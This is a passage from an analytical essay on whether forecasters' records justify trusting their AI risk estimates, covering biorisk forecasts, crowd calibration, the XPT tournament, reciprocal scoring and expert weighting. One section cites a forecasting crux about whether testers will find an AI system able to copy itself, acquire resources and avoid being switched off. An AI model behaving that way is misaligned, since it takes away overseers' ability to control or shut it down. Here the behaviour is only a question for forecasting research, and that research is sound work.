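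Nardo also points out that *AI 2027* is less precise than the 2021 essay, although a team spent months on it and looked only two years ahead instead of five. Nardo attributes this to the growing importance of politics. But lower precision doesn't necessarily mean less skill, because the 2021 essay described a single course of events, while *AI 2027* acknowledges uncertainty by giving ranges of dates.

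The best reply to Nardo is that other forecasters already have long records on politics. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions and a wide range of topics. A question about tension over Taiwan is much more like the ones they were tested on than a question about FrontierMath is. Some political questions about AI also resolve quickly. In its spring 2026 contest, Metaculus asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May, and the answer was yes. If the important questions have moved from technology to politics, a government can give more weight to forecasters with records on political questions.

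This reply works only if political forecasters get the technology roughly right, because governments react to what AI can do. Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of a new law if AI reaches some dangerous ability within a year, and a 10% chance if it does not. A superforecaster who also gives that ability a 20% chance will forecast the law at

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

If a technical forecaster is right to give the ability an 80% chance, combining that estimate with the same political judgment gives a forecast of 42%. Governments might therefore get better forecasts by asking technical forecasters what AI will be able to do and political forecasters how people will respond if AI gains those abilities.

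### Two opposite errors about biology

Forecasters have made opposite errors on two kinds of question about AI and biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. It asked them when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030. The researchers then arranged a comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

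A good record on world events did not carry over to the benchmark, and knowledge of the subject did not prevent the mistake either. The generalists had strong records on geopolitics, and 59% of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The mistake was also on a technical question, the kind on which Nardo considers the best-known AI forecasters strong.

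The same people also answered conditional questions. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. For one person's forecasts to be consistent,

overall risk = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × risk if AI does not match them

where c is the chance that AI matches them. Even if the last risk were zero, c could be at most 20%, or the overall risk would exceed 0.3%. Medians from different questions need not combine exactly, but someone who gave both answers must have thought the test result unlikely. Once it had happened, that person should have either raised the overall estimate to 1.5% or decided that the conditional estimate was wrong.

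The conditional forecasts also covered safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These forecasts are useful to governments but almost impossible to score. The conditions may never be met, and even if they are, one year without an epidemic would hardly distinguish a 1.25% risk from a 0.4% risk.

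Forecasters made the opposite error about what novices could do in a laboratory with AI's help. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a trial in which 153 people with little experience spent eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Researchers randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with AI models from summer 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many in each group would complete all three main tasks.

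| Median forecast of the share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The results amount to about five people out of 76 and four out of 77, so the difference means little. Even so, if the true rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes out of 77 would have been less than 1%.

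The comparison between groups of forecasters is less certain. Parry and colleagues found the same order in more than three quarters of their resampled data, but none of the differences they tested was statistically significant.

Someone who expected AI to be powerful would have forecast the virology test more accurately and the laboratory trial less accurately. A 2023 essay, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suggests that people who forecast short-term events may learn to expect slow change. That habit would improve their forecasts of the laboratory trial and worsen their forecasts of the virology test, even if they had no special knowledge of either.

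Respondents in the laboratory study also drew only a loose connection between the trial's results and the risk of an outbreak. Parry and colleagues asked them for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% among all respondents and 0.18% among the 15 who had forecast the trial most accurately. Ten of those 15 were superforecasters and none was a virologist, so the small difference may reflect their backgrounds more than their accuracy. When 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

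### A million forecasts by crowds

The largest comparison across subjects is of crowd forecasts. In October 2026, a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University published an analysis in *PNAS* of 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, covering 12 subjects over ten years. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok 2026) quotes the abstract, which reports that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. Statisticians call such forecasts calibrated.

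Good average calibration can hide errors that cancel out. If events given a 70% chance happen 60% of the time in one subject and 80% in another, an equal mixture of the two will look perfectly calibrated. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the team found that the platforms consistently overestimated the chance of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chance of events involving elections.

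The finding on technology is the reverse of the one on AI benchmarks, where forecasters mostly expected too little. The findings can both be true because whether a company will launch a product by a certain date is a very different question from how high a test score will rise. A government that lowered every technology forecast would have made many benchmark forecasts worse.

Calibration is also only part of accuracy. If 30% of a set of events will happen, a forecaster who gives every one of them a 30% chance is calibrated but cannot say which will happen. NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a question's life, and that their later gains in accuracy came mainly from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

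A crowd can be accurate on every subject even if none of its members is. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* describes an analysis of 1.7 million accounts, in which about 3% made persistent profits and accounted for most of the prices' accuracy. If one small group of specialists corrects the prices on elections and another corrects those on technology, the market will do well on both even if no individual's skill carries over from one to the other. The *PNAS* results therefore give governments a reason to consult crowds on many subjects, but they do not show that someone who forecasts elections well can also forecast AI.

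### AI systems and conditional questions

AI forecasting systems can answer thousands of questions of every kind, so it should be easier to measure whether their accuracy carries over than whether people's does. In the first results from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), AI systems did significantly worse than the superforecasters' median, but they have since caught up with top human forecasters on ordinary questions. According to Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, the institute tested the systems of late 2025 on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The people he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions in November 2026. They would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent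 person, and were preparing a new test.

Researchers can check whether a system's forecasts contradict each other without waiting for outcomes. Suppose a system gives a 20% chance that a share price will fall by more than 5%, and a 30% chance that it will fall by more than 10%. These forecasts contradict each other because the second event cannot happen without the first. If the system accepted bets at those odds, someone could buy a bet that pays $1 on the first event for 20 cents, sell one on the second for 30 cents, and make at least 10 cents whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest guaranteed profit that someone could make from language models' forecasts of stock returns. The forecasts contradicted each other more when the events had richer logical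 links, and irrelevant details in the question could make the problem ten times worse.

Conditional questions depend on such links, so these contradictions may help explain the poor results, although Andrews and Sarkar did not test this. Even forecasts that are fully consistent with one another can be wrong.

A correct conditional forecast can also mislead a government that wants to know what a policy would achieve. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. If it is dangerous, a strict law has an 80% chance of passing and would cut the risk of a serious accident from 20% to 10%. If it is fairly safe, the law has a 20% chance of passing and would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. The law halves the risk in both cases, but the chance of an accident is 8.2% if the law passes and 5.6% if it does not, because the law is more likely to pass when AI is dangerous. Someone who read only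 those two forecasts might conclude that the law makes an accident more likely.

A forecaster can avoid this mistake by making separate forecasts for the dangerous and safe cases. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but not for an AI system. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he knows of no studies of how well it works. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a different law, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to find the decision's true effect. They can then compare an AI system's accuracy on ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the same game.

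## Whether short-run accuracy shows whose long-run risk estimates to believe

Policymakers cannot wait until 2100 to see which forecasters were right about whether AI will cause human extinction by then. The organisers of the XPT hoped that accuracy on questions that resolve sooner would show whose long-run estimates to believe, so they asked the same people about the near future and the end of the century.

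### How far apart the estimates are

In the XPT, extinction meant the world's population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these median estimates, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, of the chance that AI will cause each by a given year.

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
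| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

People within each group also disagreed. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

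The experts who took part may not have been typical of their fields. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results quote figures from the report showing that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about extinction. The same figures show that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

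The wording of a question can also change such small numbers. According to the same discussion, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject, but could not say how much weaker. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director says that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

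### Accurate forecasters had no shared view of the risk

Once 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the quarters' median estimates of risk by 2100. The most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the others. The correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

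Strong records in other forecasting contests don't settle whose long-run risk estimates to believe either. A reader of the institute's announcement noticed that several of the strongest performers in Astral Codex Ten's annual contests, including the Metaculus crowd and possibly Peter Wildeford, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. Metaculus put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median. The reader admits to having only a handful of examples and to sharing these forecasters' concern.

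A correlation near zero could mean that accuracy and beliefs about risk are unrelated, or that 38 questions measure accuracy too poorly to show how they are related. Suppose the short-run scores have a reliability of 0.3. The risk estimates might have a reliability of 0.9, since people would probably give similar answers if asked again. By the formula given earlier for correlations between unreliable scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would then appear as

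0.4 × √(0.3 × 0.9) = 0.21

With all 169 participants, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 to be statistically significant. The institute would have had about a 78% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4.

If the observed correlation was zero, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.15. Dividing these limits by √(0.3 × 0.9), or 0.52, shows that the result would be consistent with a true correlation of up to 0.29 in either direction. The table gives the corresponding limit for smaller groups and for a reliability of 0.1, which is possible because many of the 38 questions were related or concerned rare events.

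| People compared | Largest hidden correlation, reliability 0.3 | Largest hidden correlation, reliability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 169 participants | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 88 superforecasters only | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 29 AI experts only | 0.70 | No limit |

Even a correlation of 0.29 could matter a great deal, because the risk estimates vary so much. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates runs from 0.25% to 12%. If those estimates roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is a factor of about 18. With a true correlation of 0.29, the typical estimates of the quarter of people with the most short-run skill and the quarter with the least would then differ by a factor of about eight, such as 3% versus 0.38%.

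The result counts against a very strong relationship. A true correlation of 0.6 would have produced an observed correlation of 0.31, which the institute would almost certainly have detected unless the scores' reliability was much lower than 0.3.

A correlation also shows only whether more accurate people tend to give higher or lower estimates. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and the best forecasters all give between 0.5% and 2%, while half of the worst give 0.02% and the other half give 50%. The best forecasters are much closer to the truth, but on a logarithmic scale the two groups have about the same median and the correlation is about zero. Researchers could check whether estimates vary less among the most accurate people. That would be encouraging, although people who discuss their forecasts with one another also tend to agree.

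### Why the short-run questions favoured neither side

A reader of the institute's announcement quotes a finding that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If so, the two groups would get similar scores on those questions, and even a perfectly reliable score would not show whose long-run risk estimates to believe.

Karger and colleagues similarly found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their beliefs when the embarrassment of being proved wrong is far off. The same could be true of someone who is very confident that the risk is tiny. But the contrast can also arise without bias. A person who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses human abilities should expect a few fairly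 ordinary years and then a high risk.

A survey after the tournament partly supports the second explanation. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 1% on that assumption, up from the 0.225% they had given for extinction from AI in the tournament. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The survey defined extinction slightly differently, so the comparison is rough.

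Superforecasters who became certain that such AI was coming would therefore still put the risk at only a sixth of the experts' estimate. We may be able to use forecasters' accuracy on benchmark questions to judge whom to trust about when AI will become very capable. But most of the disagreement is about what would happen after that, which none of the 38 resolved questions tested.

### Scoring people on how well they predict one another

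Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 in time, so the XPT's organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. In the basic version, the organisers randomly assign good forecasters to two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. If the other team's median is m, someone who predicts p gets a penalty of (p − m)². The penalty doesn't depend on the question's outcome, so the organisers can score the forecasts within days.

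Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this method might reward accuracy, even though it seems to reward guessing what is popular. If each team expects the other to be trying to find the truth, the truth is the most obvious answer for both to aim at. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that the organisers have to prevent the teams from colluding and from finding an easier way to match each other than studying the question.

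The method has passed one experimental test. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to predict either the outcomes of questions that would resolve or other forecasters' answers to them. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. However, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the reciprocal scoring group was predicting the answers of separately recruited superforecasters. People in that group may have assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth, which would have given them a good reason to look for the truth themselves. The experiment did not test two ordinary teams predicting each other's answers, and it could not test forecasts for the end of the century.

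In the XPT, participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted best tended to give lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters, and 0.24% for the top fifth of experts, compared with 3% for all experts. But the top fifth of experts included only five people, so one or two different answers could have changed their median a great deal.

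The obvious objection is that the method rewards conformity. People often assume that others think as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Suppose everyone simply predicts that both groups' medians equal their own estimate, and the score adds up the squared errors in percentage points. The medians were 0.38% and 3%. Someone who thinks the risk is zero gets a penalty of

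(0 − 0.38)² + (0 − 3)² = 9.1

while someone who thinks it is 10% gets 141.5. The less worried person scores far better without knowing any more about AI, or about the other participants. A score based on ratios instead of percentage points would treat low estimates less kindly.

The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. This is another reason for doubt, because superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, and they may just have known their friends' opinions.

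The institute does cite evidence that people who predict others well also tend to be accurate in the short run. That is compatible with the finding that accuracy had no correlation with the risk estimates. If skill at predicting others has a correlation of 0.4 with accuracy and −0.4 with risk estimates, the correlation between accuracy and risk estimates can still be anywhere from −1 to 0.68.

Karger and colleagues admit that two teams can agree because they share a misconception, and that no one knows how quickly the link between reciprocal scores and accuracy weakens for questions about the more distant future. Narayanan and Kapoor add that participants in future tournaments may start from the XPT's published medians and adjust them only slightly, so estimates could converge without new evidence. The best predictors' lower estimates are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

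### The search for questions that would change minds

Another way to avoid waiting until 2100 is to ask the two sides what earlier evidence would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute found the worried participants, all domain experts, through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. During eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

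The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million years. Arguments made during the project do not fully explain even these small changes. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

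The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. The researchers then looked for "cruxes", short-run questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar testing group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

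The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, according to the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, and said that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. For those answers to be consistent, their estimate if it does not happen, x, has to satisfy

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x

which makes x about 0.09%. The sceptics were willing to multiply their estimate by ten, but they were 99% sure that they would barely have to change it. The worried group expected to become less worried if years passed without such a finding. For a typical pair, one from each group, the researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

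Some questions would be more informative to one person than to both groups together. For at least half of each group, the researchers found a question at least 5% to 10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. In their example, a worried person whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 25% would lower that estimate to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance occurred, and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. But the two groups mostly found different questions informative. The worried group cared most about research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both groups would also change their views if their peers did.

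Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and about many measures of AI capabilities, did not work well as cruxes. Most of AI forecasters' resolved questions are on these subjects. Participants said that learning the answers would not change their estimates of the risk much. A forecaster's success in predicting those answers should therefore not change our own estimates much either, unless it reveals some more general ability.

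The two sides agreed about a good deal. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that a very bad outcome, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, would occur within the next thousand years. They disagreed more about timing. The median date by which they expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. A forecaster's record over three years, or even ten, is poor evidence for choosing between those dates.

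### What the 2030 questions could show

When more XPT questions resolve in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check whether the people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight. The questions include when a publicly known advanced AI first appears, how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work, what share of US output comes from software and information services, how much the planet has warmed, and whether nuclear weapons have caused significant casualties. The institute plans to compare accuracy again in 2050.

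If the same people are ahead in both periods, that would be the first direct evidence from the XPT that skill lasts over a longer period. The institute could also repeat its comparison with the risk estimates using a more reliable accuracy score. If the additional questions raised the score's reliability from 0.3 to 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.27 instead of 0.21, and with 169 people the chance of failing to detect it would fall from about 22% to 6%. These figures assume that all 169 people made forecasts on the new questions too.

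The 2030 results will say much less about which group is right about catastrophe. Suppose an observer thinks the superforecasters' and the AI experts' medians are equally likely to be the true probabilities. If AI causes no catastrophe by 2030, the observer should compare how likely each group thought that was:

99.99% / 99.65% = 1.003

This would raise the observer's confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to 50.1%. Even if no catastrophe happens by 2050, the same calculation gives only 51.1%, because the experts also thought a catastrophe by then was unlikely.

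A question on which the groups disagree more could change the observer's mind faster. Experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the observer's confidence in the experts would rise from 50% to 90%, but this should apply only to their forecasts of AI's capabilities. The survey after the tournament showed that a superforecaster could accept that such AI was coming and still think extinction very unlikely.

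### Whether anyone can check such estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI, because nobody can justify them. Forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, by calculating it from a reliable theory or by showing that their judgment has been good before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no similar past events and no such theory, and that a good record on other questions is not enough. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe it, because forecasting elections is too different from forecasting alien landings.

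Philip Tetlock defends forecasting by arguing that most events that look unique belong to a broader class. A Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but forecasters could compare it with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics and say that the difference is one of degree. For AI, though, much of the dispute is over which comparison to use. The sceptics in the institute's project started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Neither side can use its past scores to show that its comparison is right.

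Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record cannot show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a trillion questions for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score.

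That number is so large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. On those, the better forecaster has an average edge of about 0.000033 a question, with a standard deviation of about 0.00058. If the questions were independent, about 800 of this kind would be enough, or 80,000 if the organisers asked about events of every probability. An organiser who wanted to test people on rare events could therefore get useful results from hundreds of questions rather than a trillion.

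Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone gives a 3% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters and those estimates are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the disasters will happen. If none does, that person has probably been overestimating rare risks, and we have some reason to lower their estimate for AI as well. How much to lower it depends on whether a habit of overestimating risks such as bank failures and dam collapses extends to AI, so the problem of finding similar events remains.

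A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a forecast about something unprecedented. They anticipate a similar objection, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers first. This argument is about who should bear the burden of proof and gives no reason to think that the risk is low.

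In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that publishing the estimates is useful even if both groups of forecasters turn out to be wrong. Legislators who hold hearings on extinction from AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. Published estimates let them say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters, and why.

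## Whose AI risk estimates policymakers should rely on

A government that cannot check either group's estimate still has to decide how much to spend on preventing AI catastrophes. The proposal to give most weight to the forecasters with the best records depends on five claims:

1. Organisers can identify the best forecasters.
2. The best forecasters stay ahead on new questions.
3. Their advantage extends to questions about catastrophic risk.
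4. Giving their forecasts extra weight works better than taking the plain median of everyone's.
5. Forecasters keep reporting what they believe once officials act on their reports.

The conclusion depends on all five claims being true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 33%.

Organisers can identify good forecasters of world events after a season or more of questions. Skill on AI questions is harder to measure because the questions are fewer and more closely related. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two people's calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Still, good forecasters are easier to find than good experts. Leech and Yagudin, who both work in forecasting, point out in IFP's *Can Policymakers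 Trust Forecasters?* (2023) that forecasters need a public record to gain credibility, while experts can rely on publications and job titles. A minister may therefore be choosing between an excellent forecaster and an average expert.

The Good Judgment Project showed that the best forecasters of world events stay ahead. Differences among specialists are also too large to be luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, studied 49 panels, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions from their own fields. They randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel, which should have made little difference if the experts were equally good. The real panels varied far more than the scrambled ones, a result that chance would produce less than about once in a million tries. But each panel answered its questions in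 a single exercise, so the test does not show that the same experts would be ahead years later. Nobody has yet followed a whole field of AI forecasters from one period to the next.

The claim about catastrophic risk has the least support. The XPT found no link between short-run accuracy and risk estimates, though its 38 resolved questions may have been too few to detect one. Skill may not carry over even between neighbouring subjects. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) found that 27% of professional forecasters improved the group's accuracy on both European inflation and economic growth, 32% on neither and 41% on only one. If the two skills were unrelated, about half would have improved it on only one, so the skills seem only weakly related. However, the growth forecasts were so poor that there may have been little skill to carry over.

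Giving good forecasters extra weight can make a combined forecast more or less accurate, depending on how organisers calculate the weights. In Budescu and Chen's data on current events, one performance-based weighting method produced 28% less error than the simple average, and another produced 39% more.

A proper scoring rule discourages forecasters from exaggerating only if the question resolves while they still care about their score. Questions about 2100 resolve too late for that, and no experiment has tested whether people would answer them differently if their answers influenced official policy.

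The argument is therefore sound for questions like those in the forecasters' records, such as whether a government will pass a law this year. It fails for extinction because skill on ordinary questions doesn't establish skill on catastrophic ones, so governments need to consider the alternatives.

### Superforecasters, experts, trends and machines

The evidence of general forecasting skill is strongest for superforecasters, but their most famous result came from an unfair comparison. A leaked claim that top amateurs had beaten US intelligence analysts by 30% impressed many officials. Leech and Yagudin traced it to an unpublished study that used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than the analysts'. In a fair comparison, the lead was 10%, which was not statistically significant. The most damaging criticism of superforecasters on AI is Todd's finding that they underestimated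 recent progress more than experts did.

AI experts did better than superforecasters on the XPT's AI questions, and they can explain how a disaster might happen, which officials often need more than a number. IFP quotes the superforecaster Michael Story, who recalls that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's adviser during the pandemic, found explanations of how events were unfolding more useful than forecasts. But many experts misjudge how much they know. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, meaning that the true values fell inside their stated ranges about as often as they had claimed. A ministry also cannot find the accurate experts by reputation, because good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, according to Cooke in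 the magazine Resources.

The XPT's medians may also misrepresent both groups. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. If so, superforecasters in general would give less than 0.38%, and AI experts in general more than 3%.

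A government can also look for experts who are experienced forecasters. Leech and Yagudin describe a project by the forecasting company Hypermind with 217 questions about infectious diseases. Experienced forecasters were only 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. These experts had chosen to take up forecasting, so the result does not show that training other experts to forecast would help them as much.

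Extending a trend takes almost no effort, and in the XPT even the median forecast of all participants did not beat it. But it is hard to decide which trend to extend. In March 2025, Todd published figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued, and he judges that about half of them were too low. He often forecast a rate of progress halfway between the rate before 2024 and the faster rate since. Forecasters can't use this method for extinction, because there is no data series to extend.

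AI systems have roughly caught up with superforecasters on ordinary questions. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives the best systems 68.8 on ForecastBench's index, compared with 68.9 for the typical superforecaster. Someone who always gave a 68.9% chance to what actually happened would also score 68.9. Guessing scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100, so both the best systems and the typical superforecaster are closer to guessing than to perfection.

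In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of the superforecasters doubted this would mean much. Many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and finance, where machines can use plentiful data, but a question about extinction has almost no data behind it. Organisers also test so many systems that one will eventually pass by chance. An AI company would have an interest in what its own system forecast about extinction, and Harford is uneasy about relying on forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control.

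### The plain average and its rivals

A simple average or median of everyone's forecasts is hard to beat. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, uses the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that the simple average outperforms sophisticated weights that ought to do better. The usual explanation is that organisers have to estimate the weights from limited data, and the errors in those estimates outweigh what the ideal weights would gain. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), which covered Covid-19 in the United States, weighting by past performance improved the computer models' combined forecast of deaths but made the combined human forecast worse in the main comparison.

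Cooke and colleagues are the strongest critics of weighting experts equally. They argue that ignoring experts' performance makes sense only if differences in that performance are due to chance, and their scrambling test contradicts this.

Giving every forecaster equal weight also makes the result depend on how many people from each group were recruited. The XPT had 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Three quarters of the superforecasters put the risk at 1% or less, so the median across both groups would be at most 1%. With 30 superforecasters and 88 AI experts, the median would probably have been higher, even if each group's beliefs were the same. Giving each group equal weight avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as a group.

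### Weights earned on test questions

The best-known way to earn weights is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed for subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanoes. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know. For each quantity they give a low value, which they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a high value, which they think has a 5% chance of being too low. If an expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into the four resulting parts 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The model measures the mismatch as

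T = 2N × the sum over the four parts of s × ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in a part, and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this high by luck. Multiplying it by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are gives the expert's weight.

Small differences in performance produce very large differences in weight. Suppose two experts answer ten questions with equally narrow ranges. For the first expert, the four parts contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, so T is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. For the second, they contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so T is 15 and the score is 0.0018. The first expert therefore gets more than 450 times the weight of the second.

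That ratio is far too high if the questions are related. The simplest correction in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) divides T by the number of questions and multiplies it by the effective number. If the ten questions carry as much information as five unrelated ones, T halves for both experts, their scores become 0.93 and 0.057, and the ratio falls to about 16. Calleo estimates that in three studies, covering political violence, terrorism and conflict, and oil and economic growth, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones, though the figures depend on how one defines related questions.

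In the study of political violence, the standard method gave 98.2% of the weight to one of the 15 experts. That expert was the best on the panel but still poorly calibrated, since all 15 had calibration scores below 0.001.

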